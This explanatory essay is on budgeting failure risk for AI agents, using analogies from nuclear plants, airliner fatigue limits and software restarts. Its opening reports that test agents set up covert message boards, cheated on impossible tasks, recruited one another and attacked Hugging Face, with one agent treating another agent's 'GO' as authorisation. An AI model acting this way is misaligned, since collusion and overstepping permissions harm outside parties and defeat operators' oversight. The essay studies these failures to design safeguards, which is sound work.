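In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in tests of its models' hacking abilities, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events for METR from the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of individual runs.

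The 700 agents were at most about 7% of all those launched. But when the attack began, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Measuring how often a solitary agent attacks an outside company and multiplying by the number of agents would have badly underestimated the risk.

The agents also shared a cause of failure. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 test tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents with impossible tasks were looking for a way to cheat, so what one agent discovered was useful to hundreds of others.

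Separate allowances for each run did not contain the agents' joint effort. OpenAI reports that the agents pooled work and computing power across runs and continued what others had begun. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that looked for others with little of their task allowance left and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruited agents' runs but give the rest information.

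The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the records. Some agents counted as participants may have taken part only briefly. The incident can't be used to estimate a failure rate for released products, because OpenAI had left out safeguards it normally applies to them. In a later test, adding the standard ChatGPT instructions and supporting software could cut the tendency to break into computer systems more than a hundredfold.

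OpenAI had an earlier opportunity to stop. Its technical report on the incident describes an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Responders traced it to a test in which agents were already using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity disabled a shared service. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents had a new message board. The leaders responsible for the response had not understood that the old one existed or why it mattered.

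A rule ending the allowance for all runs after any unauthorised contact between them would have stopped the tests on 27 June, but it would have helped only if the person who approved the restart also knew what had happened. OpenAI has since clarified its rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

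Approval also has to come through a channel that agents can't use. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent accepted this as authorisation and continued.

### How nuclear plants ration time with broken equipment

American nuclear plants have used a risk budget that can force a shutdown for almost two decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires each plant to keep certain safety equipment in working order. If one of two redundant pumps breaks, the other can still do the job, but the operator has a fixed time, often a few days, to repair the broken one or shut down the reactor. Plants with an approved programme may calculate a longer time based on how much risk the broken equipment adds. *Provide Risk Informed Extended Completion Times*, by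 the industry task force TSTF, names the South Texas Project as the lead plant, approved in July 2007.

The operator uses a computer model of the plant to estimate how often accidents would damage the reactor core with particular equipment out of service. Subtracting the normal rate gives the added risk per year. NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation* limits the added probability of core damage from one outage to one in 100,000. A second limit, one in a million, applies to accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material early on. The time allowed for repair ends when the plant would reach either limit, or after 30 days if that is sooner.

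These invented examples use only the core damage limit.

| Added core damage risk per year | Time to use the whole allowance | Time allowed for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 73 days | 30 days |
| 1 in 5,000 | 18 days | 18 days |
| 1 in 2,000 | 7.3 days | 7.3 days |

Once operators expect to use more than a tenth of the allowance, they must reduce the risk, for instance by postponing other maintenance. In the middle row, they reach that threshold in less than two days. They also must not deliberately enter any state in which the total core damage rate exceeds one in 1,000 per year, even briefly.

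If more equipment fails, the operator must recalculate within 12 hours, or within the original fixed repair time if that is shorter. For planned work, the operator must recalculate before starting. In the middle row, ten days of repair use 55% of the allowance. If another breakdown then raised the added risk to one in 2,000 per year, the remaining 45% would last just over three days. When the time expires, the operator must begin shutdown, and in NRC's example has 36 hours to complete it.

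The programme also deals with dependent failures. When a pump breaks, engineers may not know by the end of the original repair time whether its twin has the same defect. Until they know, they must either include the higher chance of a joint failure in the calculation or take extra measures to protect the remaining equipment. If both pumps are out and the system can't do its job, the operator can't use the calculation to gain more repair time. An operator of AI agents could similarly treat every copy as suspect after one harmful failure until someone finds the cause.

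Limits on single outages alone would let a plant use a new allowance for each piece of equipment. The NRC therefore also requires periodic checks that the programme as a whole adds less than one in 100,000 to the yearly core damage risk. A single outage that uses its full allowance also uses up that yearly total.

Zoulis, in *Assessing the Impact of TSTF 505 Initiative 4B Risk-Informed Completion Times*, tested what could happen without such restraint. Using NRC's models of nine reactors, he assumed every modelled component was out of service for 30 days a year. Core damage rates rose to between about 4 and 11 times their normal values. Doubling the normal time out of service raised them by 12% to 49%. Zoulis stresses that real plants could not keep every component out of service for 30 days, and that the models included combinations of outages that the rules forbid. He concludes that the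 rates stayed below NRC's threshold of one in 10,000 per year, although one reactor slightly exceeded it in his results.

The calculations rely on years of records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and AI developers lack comparable records. NRC also requires outside experts to review each plant's model, and a plant needs permission to switch to an unapproved method of calculation. In 2016 NRC suspended its approval of one version of the programme after finding problems in plants' applications, and it accepted a revised version two years later.

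### Counting failures instead of risk

Companies that run online services often use error budgets. A service with a target of 99.9% availability can be down for up to 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If those minutes are used up early, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the service meets its target again. The team doesn't need to estimate the failure rate in advance, because it counts failures that have already happened.

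An error budget can allow a few short outages, which customers tolerate, but it can't allow any medical archives to be erased. For harmful failures, an operator could instead apply the budget to warning signs, and stop updating an agent after, for example, its permissions have blocked five attempts to run a destructive command in a month.

### If the rate behind the budget is wrong

Critics can object that a risk budget merely restates an uncertain estimate. The 33-hour allowance depends on a hazard rate of at most 0.0003 per hour, a limit based on tests that may not resemble real use. If the true rate were ten times higher, the agent would have a 9% chance of harmful failure in 33 hours instead of 1%. Stating the allowance as "1% risk" could then make people less careful than if they had no figure.

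A budget still helps when the rate it is based on is wrong. At the higher rate, an agent without a budget would have a 95% chance of causing harm in a 1,000-hour assignment, compared with 9% in the 33 hours the budget allows. The 30-day maximum in nuclear plants serves the same purpose, since it applies even when a longer repair would be safe according to the model. An operator who cannot defend an estimate of the rate can also set such a cap, but should describe it as a limit on hours and make no claim about the probability of harm.

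But limiting hours does little if the damage happens fast. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes (Srivastava and Sah, 2026, *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*). A 33-hour allowance would have allowed 44 such periods. A cap on the money at stake would have stopped the losses sooner. An equivalent cap for an AI agent might limit how many payments it can make, files it can delete or people it can contact before someone checks its work.

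### When one hour is riskier than another

Dividing 1% by a single hourly rate assumes that every hour carries the same risk. If the hazard changes with operating age, the total risk also depends on how the operator divides the hours into runs. The next table assumes that the developer's 10,000 clean hours came from 1,000 runs of ten hours, which puts an upper bound of 0.003 on the cumulative hazard over the first ten hours. It shows the highest chance of harmful failure for three values of the Weibull shape k.

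| How the operator uses the hours | k = 0.5 (hazard falls) | k = 1 (constant) | k = 2 (hazard rises) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 runs of one hour | 3.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 runs of ten hours | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 1 run of 33 hours | 0.5% | 1% | 3.2% |

If the hazard rises with k = 2, the thirty-third hour of a run is 65 times as risky as the first. A correct budget would weight each hour according to the run's age, so that running from age a to age b uses H(b) − H(a) of the allowance.

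Nobody knows this curve for AI agents, but an operator can avoid the problem by dividing the budget into runs of the length the developer tested. Three ten-hour runs stay within the 1% allowance for any value of k. Longer runs require evidence about failure risk at later ages or a separate limit on the age of a run.

The risk may depend on how many actions the agent takes rather than how many hours it runs. An operator who doesn't know which matters can limit both and stop the agent when it reaches either limit.

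### Weighing an agent's actions

A budget that only counts actions gives reading a file the same weight as deleting it. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that two sets of possible actions can look equally capable but differ in how much damage a mistake does, how easily people can inspect it and whether they can reverse it. The type of command is an unreliable guide to these differences, because even a mouse click may confirm a destructive operation. Chen and colleagues map where controls could go, but they do not test an action budget.

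Srivastava and Sah offer a formula that could set a price for each decision:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

The chance that a mistake causes damage depends on the safeguards, such as whether a person can cancel the action in time. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes a mistake in one action out of 10,000. If a mistaken edit to a draft has a 10% chance of doing $10 of damage, each edit has an expected loss of a hundredth of a cent. If a mistaken deletion of a database without a backup always costs $1 million, each deletion has an expected loss of $100. A budget of $100 would allow a million edits or one deletion.

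The accuracy of these prices depends on their inputs, and Srivastava and Sah have not validated the formula on real deployments. In their main example, they use Knight Capital's loss to calculate that the software update had a 98% chance of failing. This treats the actual loss as the average loss, which a single incident can't establish. Pricing by expected loss also allows an agent to take a tiny chance of a ruinous outcome if the average loss is low enough, so operators would still need to forbid some actions outright or require approval each time.

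*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes recalculating the risk before every action. Its system, RiskGate, lets an agent act only if the agent's estimated ability to act correctly exceeds the estimated unobserved risk by a safety margin. The risk estimate combines changes in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of different groups of people, and patterns across several actions. For instance, five transfers of $4,800 in a row to the same account suggest fraud, even though a single one may be normal. Each stage can tighten an earlier decision but never relax it.

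RiskGate checks actions one by one and also tries to predict when the agent will leave its safe range. It does not add up the risk of everything a fleet has done, so an operator would need a separate ledger. Marín and Chaudhary call the risk estimate a bound because they designed it to be cautious, which is a weaker claim than an upper limit with a stated confidence level. They say they prefer false alarms to missed dangers, yet the values they give for adjusting the thresholds penalise a false alarm twice as heavily as a miss. They have built the software and worked through two attack scenarios on paper, but leave performance measurements to later work.

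Researchers could test a weighted budget on records of past agent runs that include known harmful actions. They would compare it with a budget that counts every action equally, set the two limits so that agents complete the same amount of useful work under each, and measure how much harm occurs before each budget stops the run.

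## Lifetime limits and restarts

An operator can stay within a budget and still let one run continue past the oldest age anyone has tested. A lifetime limit prevents this by requiring operation to stop at the age where the evidence about failure risk ends. American regulators adopted such a rule for airliner structures in 2010.

### The limit of validity for airliners

Every flight pressurises and depressurises the cabin, and these repeated loads start small cracks in the metal. In April 1988 a Boeing 737 of Aloha Airlines lost an 18-foot section of its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet, with 95 people on board. The accident killed a flight attendant and injured eight passengers. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights in 35,496 hours, an average of 24 minutes each, according to the FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010). Counting hours alone would have understated the wear on the fuselage, because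 each flight loads it once, however short the flight.

Investigators concluded that many small cracks along one joint had quickly linked up. The FAA calls this condition widespread fatigue damage. It becomes more likely as an aircraft ages, and is certain if the aircraft flies long enough without intervention.

Under the 2010 rule, manufacturers must set a limit of validity for each model. This is the number of flights or hours for which they have shown, through tests and analysis, that widespread fatigue damage will not occur. Airlines may not fly an aircraft beyond this limit unless the FAA approves a longer one. Boeing and Northwest Airlines objected that a limit set before a model had much service experience would be wrong. The FAA replied that an early limit might be lower than a later one but would not be wrong, because it is based on what engineers know at the time.

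Other airlines thought the rule unnecessary because no catastrophic accident since 1988 had been directly attributable to this kind of damage. The FAA answered that it had issued about 100 safety orders on the problem in that time, a quarter of them too urgent to wait for public comment. It added that mechanics often found the cracks by chance, such as while repainting an aircraft. A trade association for makers of replacement parts warned that owners of aircraft close to the limit would see little reason to invest in maintenance. In the FAA's experience, owners had always planned for their aircraft's retirement and generally maintained them safely until then.

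The FAA expected the rule to force only one aircraft into early retirement in 20 years. Some manufacturers had long service records, so they planned limits 33% to 180% above their original design goals. The rule's main effect was therefore to make manufacturers produce the evidence for a given age before their aircraft reached it.

### The margin between tested and permitted life

A manufacturer supports a limit by putting a full-size airframe through simulated flights in a laboratory. The FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011) recommends continuing the test for at least twice the proposed limit. Engineers then apply the highest loads the structure must withstand, or take it apart and look for cracks. They treat the life of this one airframe as the average for the model, so half the fleet might develop the same damage sooner.

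If the airframe survives 120,000 simulated flights, the limit can be 60,000. Where inspections work, they must start at 40,000 flights, and the airline can wait until 60,000 to replace or modify the structure. Where they don't, it must replace or modify the structure at 40,000. A manufacturer can avoid these tasks by testing for three times the limit.

The FAA may certify a new aircraft model before its fatigue test is complete. Until the test ends, no aircraft of that model may make more than half as many flights as the test airframe has completed, so the limit rises as the test continues.

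Testing one airframe is enough only because engineers know a good deal about how metal fatigue develops. If one airframe survives to twice the lifetime limit, the zero-failure bound puts the cumulative hazard at that age at no more than 3, with 95% confidence. If the hazard rises steeply, with a Weibull shape of 4, the cumulative hazard at the limit is at most 3/2⁴, or 0.19, and the chance of failure by then is at most 17%. Testing to three times the limit lowers this bound to 3.6%. If the hazard is constant, the same two tests give bounds of only 78% and 63%. AI developers don't know the shape for their agents, so they can't assume that testing to twice the limit is enough.

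Operators can instead set the lifetime limit by testing many copies. Suppose 300 test copies start before any deployed copy and keep running. As long as none causes a harmful failure, the cumulative hazard up to the age they have reached is at most 0.01, with 95% confidence, and the operator can let deployed runs continue to that age. Raising the limit repeatedly doesn't weaken this confidence, because the limit becomes too high only when it passes the age where the cumulative hazard reaches 0.01, and the chance that all 300 copies get past that age without a harmful failure is only 5%.

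Extending an aircraft's limit also takes new evidence. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) treats an extension as a major design change, and the applicant must show that widespread fatigue damage will not occur before the new limit, which usually requires more full-scale testing. Maintenance tasks multiply as an aircraft ages. The FAA's *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011) says that a properly maintained aircraft could in theory fly indefinitely, but nobody can list in advance every part the airline would have to replace.

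### Why inspection does not replace the limit

For most of an aircraft's structure, engineers rely on damage tolerance. They assume that cracks will occur and design the structure to carry reasonable loads until inspectors find them. Tests and calculations show how long a crack takes to grow from detectable to dangerous, and the interval between inspections has to be shorter than that.

In a hypothetical example, a crack becomes detectable 12,000 flights before it becomes dangerous, so inspections every 4,000 flights give three chances to find it. If each inspection independently has an 80% chance of finding the crack, only 0.8% of such cracks are missed. But suppose many tiny cracks link up and become dangerous within 1,000 flights of becoming detectable. An inspection would then fall in that period in only a quarter of cases, and inspectors would catch the damage in 20% of all cases.

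This is why FAA guidance does not accept inspection alone for structure prone to widespread fatigue damage. Some other parts, such as landing gear, may be impractical to design for damage tolerance. Airlines replace these after a fixed "safe life", which is the tested life divided by a factor of at least three.

A monitor on an AI agent, like an inspection, can prevent harm only if some warning sign appears beforehand. A lifetime limit can also protect against deterioration that gives no warning, if the limit takes effect before the harm occurs.

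### Restarting a program before it fails

Unlike an aircraft, which must be retired when it reaches its limit, a program can be restarted. Yennun Huang and colleagues at AT&T introduced the term "software rejuvenation" in 1995 for deliberately restarting a program before it fails. In their model, a program moves from a healthy state to one where failure is likely before it actually fails, and a restart returns it to the healthy state. The operator accepts a short interruption to avoid a longer, unplanned one.

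FAA (2015) ordered airlines to switch off the Boeing 787's power repeatedly so that no aircraft stayed powered for 248 days without a break. After that long, a software counter in the generator control units overflowed. All the units would then enter a failsafe mode at the same time, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, possibly in flight. The interval is consistent with a counter that advances 100 times a second and overflows at 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion.

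Boeing found the fault in a laboratory after eight months of continuous power, according to Aviation Today's *Boeing 787 Power Issue to Receive Software Fix* (2015). As with the Patriot battery, shorter runs would not have reached the failure. Multiple generators did not protect against it either, because units started together would all overflow at the same time. Operators of AI agent fleets can reduce the risk of simultaneous failures by staggering restarts.

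The restarts were a temporary measure until FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced them with new software for the control units. Restarts suited this fault unusually well because engineers knew exactly how long the units could run before it occurred, and the counter reset completely when the power was removed.

### When restarts lower the failure rate

Suppose an operator restarts a system every τ hours and each restart is a true renewal. Every run then adds a cumulative hazard of H(τ). After n runs, the total is n·H(τ) over nτ hours, so the long-run failure rate is

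H(τ) / τ

per hour. In the Weibull model, H(τ) is proportional to τ^k, which makes this rate proportional to τ^(k−1). Shorter runs lower it if k is above 1, leave it unchanged if k = 1 and raise it if k is below 1. The systems below again have a cumulative hazard of 0.01 at 100 hours, and each has to operate for 1,000 hours.

| Restarts | k = 0.5 (hazard falls) | k = 1 (constant) | k = 2 (hazard rises) |
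|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Every 100 hours | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Every 10 hours | 27% | 9.5% | 1% |

Restarts return a system to its early hours of operation, which lowers the risk of failure if the hazard rate rises with running time and raises it if the rate falls.

A system with a bathtub curve has both problems. The earlier example, which combined early defects, shocks and wear, had about a 50% chance of failing in 1,000 hours. Replacing it with a new system every 100 hours would raise that chance to 68%, while replacing it once, at hour 500, would lower it to 42%.

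Restarts carry risks of their own. If each one adds a cumulative hazard of r, the long-run rate becomes [H(τ) + r] / τ. For the system with k = 2 and r = 0.0001, restarting every ten hours is best and gives about a 2% chance of failure over 1,000 hours. Restarting every hour would raise the chance to nearly 10%, almost all of it from the restarts.

The shape of the hazard for AI agents is in dispute. Ord notes that estimates of k stayed near 0.6 as models improved, because the improvement came from a lower hazard at every age. If k is 0.6 within each task, dividing one long run into 100 short ones would multiply the cumulative hazard by 100^0.4, or about 6.3. If the hazard only appears to fall with age because the data mix easy and hard tasks, restarting the same task would not bring back a high early hazard, because the task would be no harder than before.

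### The 1,000-hour assignment in ten-hour runs

The operator in the hypothetical case can avoid this dispute. The developer's 1,000 clean runs of ten hours put an upper limit of 0.003 on the cumulative hazard of a ten-hour run, with 95% confidence. If the operator divides the assignment into 100 fresh runs of that length, the cumulative hazard is at most

100 × 0.003 = 0.3

and the chance of harmful failure is at most 26%, whatever happens to the hazard after the tenth hour. For one unbroken run, the same test record gave anything from a 5% limit to no useful limit at all, depending on k.

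Restarting removes the need to extrapolate from ten hours to 1,000, but it does not lower the limit that the tests support, and 26% is still too high for most work. Without that extrapolation, the monitor's contribution is also easier to establish. With restarts every ten hours, a monitor that lets 1.5% of failures through lowers the limit to about 0.45% for any shape, at the same 90% confidence.

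Testing also becomes faster. Without a monitor, a 1% limit on failure risk for the whole assignment requires 30,000 ten-hour runs without a failure. With enough copies running in parallel, a developer could finish these runs in a day, which leaves time to test every version of an agent that changes monthly.

All of this depends on the hundredth run starting in the same condition as the runs in the test.

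### What survives an agent's restart

Lynden Air Cargo told the FAA that it could renew the whole airframe of its L-382G aircraft by replacing the fatigue-prone wing sections. The FAA agreed that an airline could replace those sections, but said other areas might also need replacing as the aircraft aged. Only an evaluation of the entire airframe could show which areas. Clearing an AI agent's context similarly renews only part of the system.

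| What a run leaves behind | Removed by clearing the context? | What the operator would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the agent's context | Yes | Nothing more |
| Notes and summaries for the next run | No | Check them against the original sources, or delete them |
| Files, program code and databases | No | Restore a version known to be good |
| Accounts, passwords and permissions | No | Withdraw them and issue only those the next run needs |
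| Messages, payments and published documents | No | Send corrections or seek refunds, where possible |

The upper limit on failure risk can be much higher if restarts fail to remove even a small part of the rise in hazard. Suppose the agent's hazard rises with k = 2 at the highest rate the tests allow. If restarts every ten hours removed all of the rise, the limit would be 26%. It would be 45% if 1% of the rise came from files and notes that restarts leave in place, and 96% if 10% did. The surviving part would be almost impossible to detect in a ten-hour test.

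Restoring an earlier state can cause new harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites research showing that a restored agent may repeat completed actions, including payments. Conventional software often avoids this by attaching an identifier to each request, so the receiving system can ignore duplicates. But a restored agent's model writes the request again, and if the wording or contents differ, the identifier may not match. Many agent frameworks also keep no record of which actions have taken effect outside the agent. An operator could keep this record in separate software and check it before the agent sends any payment or message.

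A restart does not remove a cause of failure that lies outside the run. After the July 2026 restart, OpenAI's test agents soon had a new message board, and many still had the impossible tasks that gave them a reason to use it.

### Errors in the handover

An agent that starts with an empty context needs to know what its predecessor did. If the predecessor writes a summary, its false beliefs may pass into the next run, which has less evidence to correct them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs. In 71 of them, the first error was in an agent's own goals, plans, context, summaries or memory, and in another 11 it was in what the agents shared, such as messages, delegated tasks and handover records. These figures show that errors often start in the kind of information a handover passes on, but they don't give an error rate per handover, because the sample contains no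 successful runs.

Two of the experiments described earlier come close to testing a restart. Sinha and colleagues found that removing old turns helped, which suggests that clearing the context can remove one cause of a rising error rate, at least in non-thinking models. But in Serval's experiment, the model kept a planted miscount until an outside program corrected it, and a new run might likewise carry forward a wrong figure in a summary.

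Both experiments used artificial tasks and counted wrong answers. A more direct test would give agents the same long assignments under three conditions: one unbroken run, restarts with a summary written by the agent, and restarts with a record kept by separate software. Researchers would compare the number of harmful failures per assignment, including any that the handovers caused.

Until such results exist, operators have to allow for the risk that handovers add. The 1,000-hour assignment has 99 of them. If each added a one-in-1,000 chance of harmful failure, the upper limit on the risk of harmful failure over the whole assignment would rise from 26% to about 33%. The developer can avoid estimating this risk separately by starting each test run with a predecessor's notes and files, as a real run would start, so that the limit of 0.003 per run already includes handover errors. The tests then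 have to include handovers from late in an assignment, which requires running long sequences to produce them. This would be easier if each new run received only a short checked record and a clean copy of the files, because starting conditions would vary less between runs.

### What long work loses when it is split

One objection to frequent restarts is that long work benefits from continuity. A person who has spent two weeks on a program knows which repairs failed and why an odd line of code is there, and may be less likely to make a mistake than a newcomer. The low k estimated for people is consistent with this, though mixing could also produce it. An agent that restarts every ten hours loses whatever it learned but did not write down.

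Restarts could greatly reduce an agent's chance of success if its hazard of failure falls during a run. For example, if an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 100-hour job in one run and its hazard follows a Weibull distribution with k = 0.6, splitting the job into ten fresh 10-hour runs that must all succeed lowers that chance to 18%.

That calculation leaves out the chance to repeat a failed part. Each ten-hour run succeeds 84% of the time. If someone checks the work after each run and allows one fresh attempt at any part that failed, the chance of completing the job rises to 77%, with about 16% more running time. This assumes that the check recognises bad work and that the second attempt is independent of the first. Repeating a run also cannot undo harm, such as a leaked document. Splitting a job may therefore make it more likely to succeed and, if the hazard for harm also falls with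 age, more likely to cause damage.

An agent can also lose track of its work without being restarted. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a simulated vending business in which every model tested had some runs that went off course through forgotten orders, misread delivery schedules or repeated loops. A written record of open orders would help such an agent whether or not it restarted.

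The operator can reduce the loss from restarts by placing them at natural breaks, such as after a finished component has passed its tests, as long as no run exceeds the tested age. If the work has no suitable break within ten hours, the developer can test longer runs and raise the limit. Another thousand ten-hour runs without a failure would not justify raising the limit to eleven hours.
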